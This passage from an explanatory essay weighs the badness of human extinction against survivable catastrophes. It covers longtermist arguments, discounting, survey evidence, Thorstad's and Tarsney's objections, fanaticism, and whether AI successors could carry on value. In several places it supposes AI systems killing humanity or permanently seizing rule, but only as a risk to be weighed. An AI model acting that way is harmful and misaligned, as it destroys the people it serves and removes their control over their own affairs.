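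That example is a serious problem for anyone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. But it concerns people who exist and die in an accident. Someone can accept that their deaths matter and still deny that anything is lost when people are never born. Parfit admitted that he hadn't found a theory that solved all these problems.

### Astronomical numbers

In 2013, Nick Bostrom quantified Parfit's comparison. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives. He calculated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. The numbers become far larger if people settle other star systems or if computers can run conscious minds.

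Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. The galaxies around ours contain about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom estimated that removing one percentage point of existential risk was worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

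Bostrom's later paper on the timing of superintelligence gives nearly the opposite advice, because it counts only people who already exist, and they wouldn't live through a delay of 10 million years.

### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend the view that the effect of our actions on the far future is their most important feature. Their main argument compares the good that money can do now with the good it can do for people more than about a century away:

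1. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Few well-tested programs do more good in the near term.
2. The expected number of future lives is enormous. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and their most cautious is 10¹⁴, which assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years and no settlement of space.
3. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. But some conditions, once they begin, last for a very long time, and extinction is the clearest example.
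4. People can spend money now to make extinction less likely.

The last step needs numbers, and these are their estimates of the future lives that $100 adds or saves on average:

| Use of the money | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's past survey of large asteroids | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km wide | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
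| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the main estimate, everything in the table does vastly more good than mosquito nets. On the most cautious one, only the AI opportunity still does, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance over the coming century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least one in 100 such catastrophes. The 0.1% figure is modest, since superforecasters gave extinction by AI a 0.38% chance. The one-in-100 figure is a guess, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard data exist.

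The guess could be very wrong without changing the result. With 10¹⁴ future lives, $1 billion only has to remove one part in 400,000 of the AI risk to match the 250,000 lives that mosquito nets would save. If only today's 8 billion people count, the same $1 billion saves about 80,000 lives in expectation under the original guess, about a third as many as the nets. On these figures, AI safety is the better use of the money only if future people count.

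Besides extinction, they consider permanent rule by an AI or a dictator. The future population could then be very large, and the loss would be that people lived worse lives.

The argument so far is about which actions do the most good. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) argue in *The moral case for long-term thinking* that people are often morally required to choose those actions, because the benefits are so large and the personal sacrifice is small.

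It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond the next few billion dollars. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure it would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say they think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is right.

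### The future multiplier

Nobody has to accept numbers like 10²⁴ to see how future generations change the division of expected harm. Let k be the future multiplier, the value of all future generations as a multiple of the value of everyone alive now. (It has nothing to do with the power k used earlier for the dislike of large death tolls.) Extinction then costs 1 + k, where the 1 stands for the present population. A survivable catastrophe costs d, the average fraction of humanity it kills, provided the survivors recover and later generations are no worse off. If E is the probability of extinction and S the probability of a survivable catastrophe, then

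extinction's part of expected harm = E(1 + k) / [E(1 + k) + S × d].

For the superforecasters' AI forecasts, E is 0.38% and S is 1.75%. With d at 20% and k at 1, the formula gives 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.35), or 68%. The table does the same for other forecasts from the 2022 tournament:

| Forecasters and cause | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k at which extinction reaches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
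| Superforecasters, AI | 52% | 68% | 92% | 99% | Above half at k = 0 |
| AI experts, AI | 63% | 77% | 95% | 99% | Above half at k = 0 |
| Best reciprocal scores, AI | 20% | 34% | 74% | 96% | 2.9 |
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 9% | 16% | 51% | 90% | 9.6 |
| Superforecasters, engineered pathogens | 6% | 11% | 41% | 86% | 14.8 |

Extinction dominates the expected harm from AI even with little weight on the future, because forecasters think an AI catastrophe is unusually likely to cause extinction. Without counting future generations, the superforecasters' figures put the expected harm from extinction at about 1.1 times that from survivable catastrophes for AI, but only 0.09 times for nuclear war. Counting the future multiplies both ratios by 1 + k. For extinction to dominate the nuclear risk as much as it dominates the AI risk, 1 + k must be about 11.5 times as large for nuclear war.

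Counting future generations also changes which danger ranks first. On the superforecasters' figures, AI overtakes nuclear war in expected harm once k passes about 0.4, so someone could give all future generations together less than half the weight of the present one and still rank AI first.

If the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for extinction is ten times too high but their forecast for catastrophe is right, the AI row becomes 8%, 15%, 50% and 90%, almost the same as the row for nuclear war.

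If every future life counts as much as a present one, k is about 12,500 on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, and more than a million on Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶. At 12,500, extinction already accounts for at least 99.8% of expected harm in every row. Whether the true number of future lives is 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ therefore hardly affects the division between survivable disasters and extinction, though it matters a great deal for how much to spend on preventing either.

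AI adds a further complication because AI systems might outlive the people they killed. Greaves and MacAskill count future beings of comparable moral status as part of the human future, even if they aren't biological. If an AI civilization realized half the value of a human one, extinction by AI would lose only half of k. Halving k makes little difference when k is large. For example, reducing it from 10 to 5 lowers extinction's share of the superforecasters' total from 92% to 87%.

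### What discounting does to k

A discount rate reduces the weight of each year compared with the one before, and even a low rate brings k down from the thousands to single figures. Suppose the population stays constant and everyone alive has 40 years left, the rough average that Bostrom used in 2003. People alive now then account for the next 40 years of human life, and future generations account for everything after that. With a yearly discount rate r,

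k = 1 / (e^(40r) − 1).

| Discount rate | k | Extinction's part, superforecasters on AI | Extinction's part, superforecasters on nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.5 | 97% | 71% |
| 1% | 2.0 | 77% | 22% |
| 3% | 0.4 | 61% | 12% |

At a 3% discount rate, future generations barely affect the result for nuclear war. A growing population would raise k, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that the case for preventing extinction could still hold with some discounting. Whether it does depends on the rate and on how soon the population grows. At 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now has less than 1/10⁴³ of the weight of a life today. Bostrom thought computers around nearby stars could support 10³⁸ lives per century, but a century of those lives, that far in the future, would together count for less than one present life.

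Which rate is right depends on the reason for discounting, and people give three very different reasons.

The first is impatience, which means giving later benefits less weight just because they are later. This may be harmless when people do it in their own lives. Between generations, however, a rate of 3% a year makes one death today as bad as about 3 million deaths 500 years from now. MacAskill and colleagues reject this kind of discounting because they think the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. A government's duty to its present citizens may explain why it would use such a rate, but it doesn't show that later deaths are less bad.

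Growing wealth is a better reason to discount money. If people in 2100 are four times as rich as we are, an extra $100 will probably do them less good than it would do us. But their wealth doesn't make their deaths a smaller loss, and richer people usually pay more to avoid dying. Shulman and Thornley's rate of 7% a year is reasonable in a cautious estimate of a ten-year program's value. Applying it to whole generations would reduce k to about 0.06, which growing wealth can't justify.

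The remaining reason is that the future may never come. If humanity might die out anyway in 2200, preventing extinction in 2100 saves less than it seems to. This applies even if all lives matter equally, because an expected value has to include the chance that future lives never happen. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 9.5% chance of extinction within 100 years, according to *Existential risk from a Thomist Christian perspective*. That is about 0.1% a year, which makes k about 25.

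A rate based on this reason should match the danger that remains after the catastrophe in question has been avoided. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that humanity would last at least 87,000 years if natural causes were the only threat, and a yearly risk that low would make k about 2,200. People who reject impatience could therefore easily choose a k of 25 or 2,200, depending on how long they expect human-made dangers to last. On the superforecasters' AI figures, extinction makes up at least 97% of expected harm either way.

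### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Parfit guessed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They replaced the nuclear war with an unnamed catastrophe and lowered the first death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked the absence of a catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference was greater.

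The British and American participants each saw one of five versions:

- The control version gave only the three outcomes.
- The zebra version replaced the world's people with the world's zebras.
- In the sterilization version, 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children, and nobody was killed.
- The long-term version added a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future.
- In the utopia version, humanity went on to live for a very long time in a world far better than today's, unless everyone died.

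The students saw only the control and utopia versions. So did 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. These are the shares who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one:

| Version | British | Americans | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
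| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

(The percentages leave out participants who ranked the outcomes differently, who were 17% of the British control group and 34% of the students' control group.)

Parfit guessed right about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants focused on the immediate deaths and overlooked the long run. The zebra and sterilization versions support the claim about immediate deaths, since more people chose the second step when the victims weren't human or didn't die, though the effect of the sterilization version narrowly missed statistical significance among Americans. The reminder supports the claim about the long run, but 50% of the British and 61% of the Americans who saw it still chose the first step.

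If survivors recover fully, the first step is a loss of 0.8 of the present population and the second is a loss of 0.2 + k, so the second is greater only if k is above 0.6. Taken literally, the answers of about three-quarters of the British control group imply that they give all future generations less than 0.6 of the weight of the living. On the superforecasters' figures, someone who gives future generations that little weight should still think extinction makes up 52% to 63% of the expected harm from AI, but at most 13% of the harm from nuclear war.

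That reading assumes participants believed humanity would recover, and the control version didn't mention recovery. Someone who thinks humanity has only an even chance of recovering from an 80% loss should always call the first step greater, however much they value the future, because that step already removes half of the future's expected value. Participants given the utopia version read that humanity would recover to its original size, while those given the long-term reminder read only that it could recover. Some of the rise from 50% to 77% among the British may therefore come from the promise of recovery and not, as Schubert and colleagues suggest, from the quality of the future.

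A separate survey of 183 Americans suggests another reason for the low weight on future people, which is that many people may not think extra happy lives are good. Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, respondents averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint.

The same team ran the replications with American and student samples, and no independent group appears to have published another. The closest later work, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the 2019 paper and didn't repeat the three-way comparison. In that study, about two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants said extinction within a century would be bad. Americans ranked preventing it sixth among eight priorities, below healthcare, poverty, education,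 homelessness, and law and order.

The median American in that study put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% to become society's highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not make those participants more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare or schools. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change their priorities either.

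## Should a small chance of losing the whole future dominate the sum?

Several philosophers see good reasons not to let extinction dominate expected harm, even if future generations count. The future may be much shorter than a million years, too unpredictable to influence, or not worth having. Some people accept that the future could be enormous but deny that a small chance of losing it should outweigh everything else.

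### If the danger never ends

A large future multiplier, k, depends on humanity lasting a long time after it avoids the catastrophe in question. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that people who think this century is very dangerous have reason to doubt that humanity will last that long.

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each brings the same probability r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

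V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a program cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gets this century plus the expected future after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The program is therefore worth

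fr × v/r = fv.

The program's gain does not depend on the risk r, because a higher r gives the program more risk to remove but shortens the expected future in the same proportion. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the program raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If r is 2% and f is unchanged, the chance rises only from 98% to 98.2%, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Even a program that removed all of this century's risk would gain only one century.

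Growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but mostly if the risk is already low. If the value of a century rises in proportion to the time that has passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when r, the risk per century, is 20%, and 50 centuries when r is 0.2%. Making the cut permanent helps less than one might expect. Without growth, and with r at 20%, lowering the risk by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of one century.

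Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists often ignore this background risk, and that they confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all periods. Cutting the risk of extinction over the next billion years by one percentage point is much harder than cutting this century's risk by the same amount, because humanity would have to stay safe for ten million centuries.

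If the risk stays high, this argument rules out numbers like 10²⁴ future lives. It has much less effect on the split between extinction and survivable disasters. For a constant population whose members have 40 years left on average, as in the earlier calculation of discount rates, a permanent risk of 20% per century makes k about 11. Using the superforecasters' figures, extinction then still accounts for 93% of the expected harm from AI. At 50% per century, k is about 3 and extinction's share is 82%.

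### A time of perils

Many people who think the present is dangerous expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the period in which a species has powerful technology but has not yet learned to control it.

Thorstad uses a comparison to explain why the length of a dangerous period matters so much. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but will have a long life if they survive, should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the danger instead lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

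Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part can never exceed fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. These are Thorstad's results for a 10% cut when r is 20%, measured in centuries:

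| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. A fall in risk from 20% to 1% isn't enough to make the value astronomical.

Thorstad doubts three common reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as a single community. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting humanity could make their governments care at most about 20 times as much about global risks. Another is that settling space would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates this century's existential risk at one in 10,000 from all natural causes and one in six overall, and a colony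 on Mars might not protect people from a hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad considers the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for thinking that the risk can eventually fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, that spending can eventually push the risk toward zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the risks people fear most come from new technology. Governments may also spend too little, since each country bears only part of the harm from a global disaster.

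Thorstad leaves aside a fourth reason, which matters most here. AI itself might end the dangerous period. A powerful AI that stayed under human control could detect engineered viruses and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. If so, most of the danger would be over once humanity had survived the arrival of superintelligence. But a single system powerful enough to keep everyone safe for thousands of years would also be powerful enough to make a dictatorship permanent.

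Forecasters disagree about which pattern to expect. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's figures imply a risk of only about 0.2% per century after 2200 if the world gets that far, while the skeptics' figures imply about 3%. Both figures include outcomes milder than extinction and exclude dangers unrelated to AI. The people most worried about AI thus expected something close to a time of perils, the pattern in which preventing extinction now is most valuable.

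That pattern can matter even if it is unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if there is almost no chance that risk will ever fall close to zero. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. The 10% cut is then worth about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times its value under constant risk.

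*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point about the Stern Review's assumption of a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. If the two estimates are equally credible, k is about 25 on Stern's and 250 on Ng's, and the average is about 137. Averaging the two risks first would give a k of only 45, because a single average risk leaves out the possibility of a very long future. This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that risk will stay high, although it makes the result depend heavily on the more hopeful estimate.

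### Predicting effects a thousand years away

A long future is a reason to act only if people can tell which actions will improve it. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declined toward chance for events about five years away. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether a similar problem defeats attempts to help people thousands of years from now.

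Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is to fund public health programs, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is to make it slightly more likely that humanity will still exist in 1,000 years. That benefit lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. Humanity might die out anyway, or another civilization might have arisen in its place if it had died out. If such events occur at a rate of r per year, the chance that the benefit lasts for t years is e^(−rt).

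If people never settle other star systems and each year of civilization is worth u, the expected gain is roughly

p × u / r,

where p is the increase in the probability of survival. Tarsney chooses a deliberately low p. If all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it could surely change the probability by at least one percentage point, and $1 million buys about two trillionths of that effort. This makes p equal to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With u at 6 billion healthy years, the money does more good than public health only if r is below about one in 83 million per year. If people do settle other stars, the value of civilization grows with the cube of time, and r only has to be below about one in 7,400.

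The result depends on p as much as on r. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI spending implies a p of about 10⁻⁸ for $1 million, 500,000 times Tarsney's figure, provided humanity would otherwise survive the rest of the millennium. With that p, preventing extinction has the higher expected value even without space settlement, as long as r is below 0.6% per year. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity even odds of surviving this century, or a risk of about 0.7% per year, which is one of the most pessimistic published estimates. So the uncertain effects of present spending on AI risk may be a bigger problem for longtermists than the unpredictability of the far future.

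Tarsney also suspects that long-term predictions are more reliable for extinction than for changes to institutions or values, which later generations can undo. This is a reason to be less sure that disempowerment would be permanent, since an AI-run government might look permanent but fall after 300 years.

Uncertainty about r favors the long-term option, as it did with Thorstad's model. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. Even with Tarsney's low p, the long-term option then has at least 47 times the expected value of public health. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million possibility, which the money has a minuscule chance of affecting. Tarsney concludes that longtermism withstands the challenge if we maximize expected value, but that the case for it may depend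 on accepting very small probabilities of enormous gains.

### Fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes an extreme version of that choice. You can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain, or to fund research into an exotic form of matter that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. If you maximize expected value and count every life equally, you should fund the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Fanaticism is the general view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

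Most people find it absurd to let a tiny chance of an enormous loss dominate the sum, but avoiding this is surprisingly hard. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. You accept each time, because the prize grows tenfold and the chance of getting it barely falls. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of getting any extra years is below one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

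There are three ways to respond, each with a cost:

- **Accept the last ticket.** Beckstead and Thomas call this "reckless". It leads to an obsession with infinity, because any chance of an infinite reward beats every finite one. A religious promise of eternal bliss could then outrank the survival of humanity for a billion years.
- **Refuse one of the swaps.** This is "timid". At some point you must turn down a prize of any size to avoid a tiny drop in probability.
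- **Accept every swap but deny that the last ticket is better than the first.** "Better than" then no longer puts the tickets in a consistent order.

Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%, which seems clearly better. Repeat the change 1,000 times, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and lowering the smaller by one, and the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people but no longer saves anyone in the remaining 0.1%. Timidity sounds like common sense, but a timid person must sometimes reject a step of this kind.

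One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on the total value of happy lives, however many there are. But then the value of helping people here depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty could become trivial because things once went very well in distant galaxies. Wilkinson gives a similar example, in which the choice between two gambles today depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines both arguments, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egyptian one against objections by Russell and others.

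Another way is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. This rule fails because any outcome can be divided into smaller ones. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, and ignoring every one of them would mean ignoring the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas suggest an improved rule that ignores only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, except to break ties. It avoids this problem within a single gamble, but it is still timid.

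Wilkinson thinks our intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than an operation with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. These are real mistakes, but they involve probabilities that occur in ordinary life, so they don't show what we should do about a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

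### Are the probabilities of AI extinction tiny?

The most relevant forecasts of human extinction from AI this century range from about 0.1% to 10%, far higher than the probabilities in these examples. The average American has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident over ten years, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt to reduce that risk.

A single donor's chance of making a difference is much smaller. Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies that $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, so a $100 gift has about a one-in-a-trillion chance. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people are allowed to ignore such long shots, because nobody lives long enough for them to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so a policy of taking good long shots will turn out well across all of them.

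That reply works better for medical research than for extinction. A thousand unlikely research projects may produce a few cures, but everyone who gives money to prevent extinction is trying to prevent the same event, which happens once or not at all. Still, ten million people who each give $100 together buy the one-in-100,000 chance. A government that can lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point isn't dealing with tiny probabilities.

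Estimates of the future's size may also rely on very small probabilities. An estimate of 10²⁴ lives could depend on an unlikely chain of events, such as settling the galaxy and remaining safe for millions of years, but a multiplier of 10 or 100 does not depend on one. Someone who rejects fanaticism can therefore dismiss the astronomical estimates and still accept that extinction makes up over 90% of the expected harm from AI. According to a summary of her paper, Petra Kosonen argues that even the case for longtermism can hold if we ignore tiny probabilities.

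### Does preventing a life harm anyone?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so the absence of future generations does not count as a loss and k is zero. This fits the common belief that couples have no duty to have children just because the children would be happy.

Parfit's objection that policies change which people are born is one serious problem for this view. A comparison of three possible worlds shows another. In the first, Ann never exists. In the second she has a good life, and in the third a wonderful one. If creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, the second and third worlds are each exactly as good as the first. They must then be as good as each other, even though the third is clearly better for Ann.

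A defender of a person-affecting view can say that the worlds with Ann can't be ranked against the world without her, rather than that they are equal to it. This removes the contradiction, but if a future with trillions of people can't be ranked against an empty one, it may also be impossible to rank survival against an extinction that kills 8 billion people, because the comparison includes all those unborn lives. Hardly anyone who holds a person-affecting view wants to accept that conclusion.

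Many people also believe that it is wrong to create a miserable life but not a duty to create a happy one. If future misery counts and future happiness doesn't, k is negative. Almost any long future contains some terrible lives, so extinction would prevent a great deal of harm without losing any good that counts. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable needs some other reason to give future happiness weight.

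The alternatives also have problems. If we judge outcomes by total happiness, a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If we judge them by average happiness, whether it is good to have a happy child depends on how happy everyone else in history was, including people in ancient Egypt.

Someone unsure which view is right could average k across them. If there is a 90% chance that k is zero and a 10% chance that it is 100, the average is 10. Tarsney points out that a small degree of belief in the total view can then determine the answer. Some philosophers don't think moral theories should be averaged like forecasts, and Beckstead and Thomas warn that anyone who averages them and has any belief in a reckless theory becomes reckless too.

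Wilkinson notes that person-affecting views can also produce fanatical conclusions, because a single existing person could in principle live for an unlimited time.

### What if the future is bad?

So far k has been positive, which assumes, perhaps wrongly, that future lives would be good on the whole. People kill tens of billions of farmed animals a year, many after lives in cramped conditions, and Tarsney notes that one could argue either way about whether a future civilization would be good for animals. A permanent dictatorship could also make most human lives miserable.

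Suppose a good future has a k of 100 and a bad one has a k of −100. If the future has a 70% chance of being good, the average k is 40. If the odds are even, the average is zero, the same k as on a person-affecting view. If the average falls below −1, the formula counts extinction as a gain.

One reply to the fear of a bad future is that people who survive can discover that they are treating animals or each other terribly and stop, whereas extinction allows no correction. But in the worst futures, decent people probably have no power to change anything. A better reason not to welcome extinction is that someone who fears a bad future can work to improve it, for instance by preventing dictatorship, without giving up the chance of a good one.

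### AI systems as successors

If AI systems outlived humanity and had lives of value, extinction by AI would cost less than extinction by nuclear war.

People who rely on astronomical estimates of the future can't easily dismiss this possibility, because most of the lives in those estimates are digital. Tarsney considers one future in which biological people settle other planets, averaging 300 million per star, and another in which computers powered by each star run 10²⁵ happy minds. If digital minds can have good lives, then in principle the AI systems that replaced us could too.

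Artificial lives could be good, but that is weak evidence that an AI indifferent to human lives would create good ones. A system could be intelligent enough to defeat humanity without feeling anything. It might also be conscious and miserable, or fill the galaxy with machinery that works without happy minds.

If the AI civilization realizes a fraction a of the future's value, the loss from extinction by AI is 1 + (1 − a)k, where 1 is the loss of everyone alive today. Even with k at 100 and a at 90%, that comes to 11, and extinction makes up 92% of the superforecasters' expected harm from AI. If the machines suffer, a is negative, and extinction by AI is worse than extinction by war.

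The ranking of dangers is more sensitive. With k at 100, nuclear war has a higher expected harm than AI on the superforecasters' figures once a passes about 80%. If a were well above 100%, because machines lived far better than people ever could, the formula would count killing 8 billion people as an improvement. Most people would reject the formula for that reason, on the grounds that the living have a right not to be killed to make room for happier successors.

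If a permanent takeover kills nobody, the size of the loss depends almost entirely on the value of a. If AI rulers produced as good a future as humans would have, people would mainly lose control over their own affairs. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could still consider that a catastrophe, even if everyone lived comfortably.

### Changing the multiplier or rejecting the sum

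Most of these objections change k and leave the rest of the calculation alone. This is how they affect extinction's part of expected harm on the superforecasters' figures, assuming again that a survivable catastrophe kills 20% of humanity:

| Assumption | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| k is 100 | 99% | 90% |
| k is 100 if the future is good (70% likely), −100 if it is bad | 98% | 79% |
| Risk stays at 20% per century (k about 11) | 93% | 52% |
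| k is 100, but AI successors realize 90% of the future's value | 92% | 90% |
| Risk stays at 50% per century (k about 3) | 82% | 28% |
| Preventing lives harms no one (k is 0) | 52% | 9% |

Extinction's share of expected AI harm falls to about half only under the person-affecting view or the belief that the future is about as likely to be bad as good.

The objection to fanaticism and the appeal to rights reject the calculation itself, so no choice of k can resolve them. For someone who ignores extreme outcomes below some probability, the result depends on that threshold. At 0.1%, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI still counts, but the 0.088% from those with the best reciprocal scores does not. A 1% threshold also excludes the superforecasters' figure, leaving survivable catastrophes as all of their expected harm from AI, while the AI experts' 3% still counts. The result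 also depends on how one groups the dangers. Superforecasters gave extinction from all causes a 1% chance, so a person using the 1% threshold could ignore each cause separately and still have to take extinction seriously.
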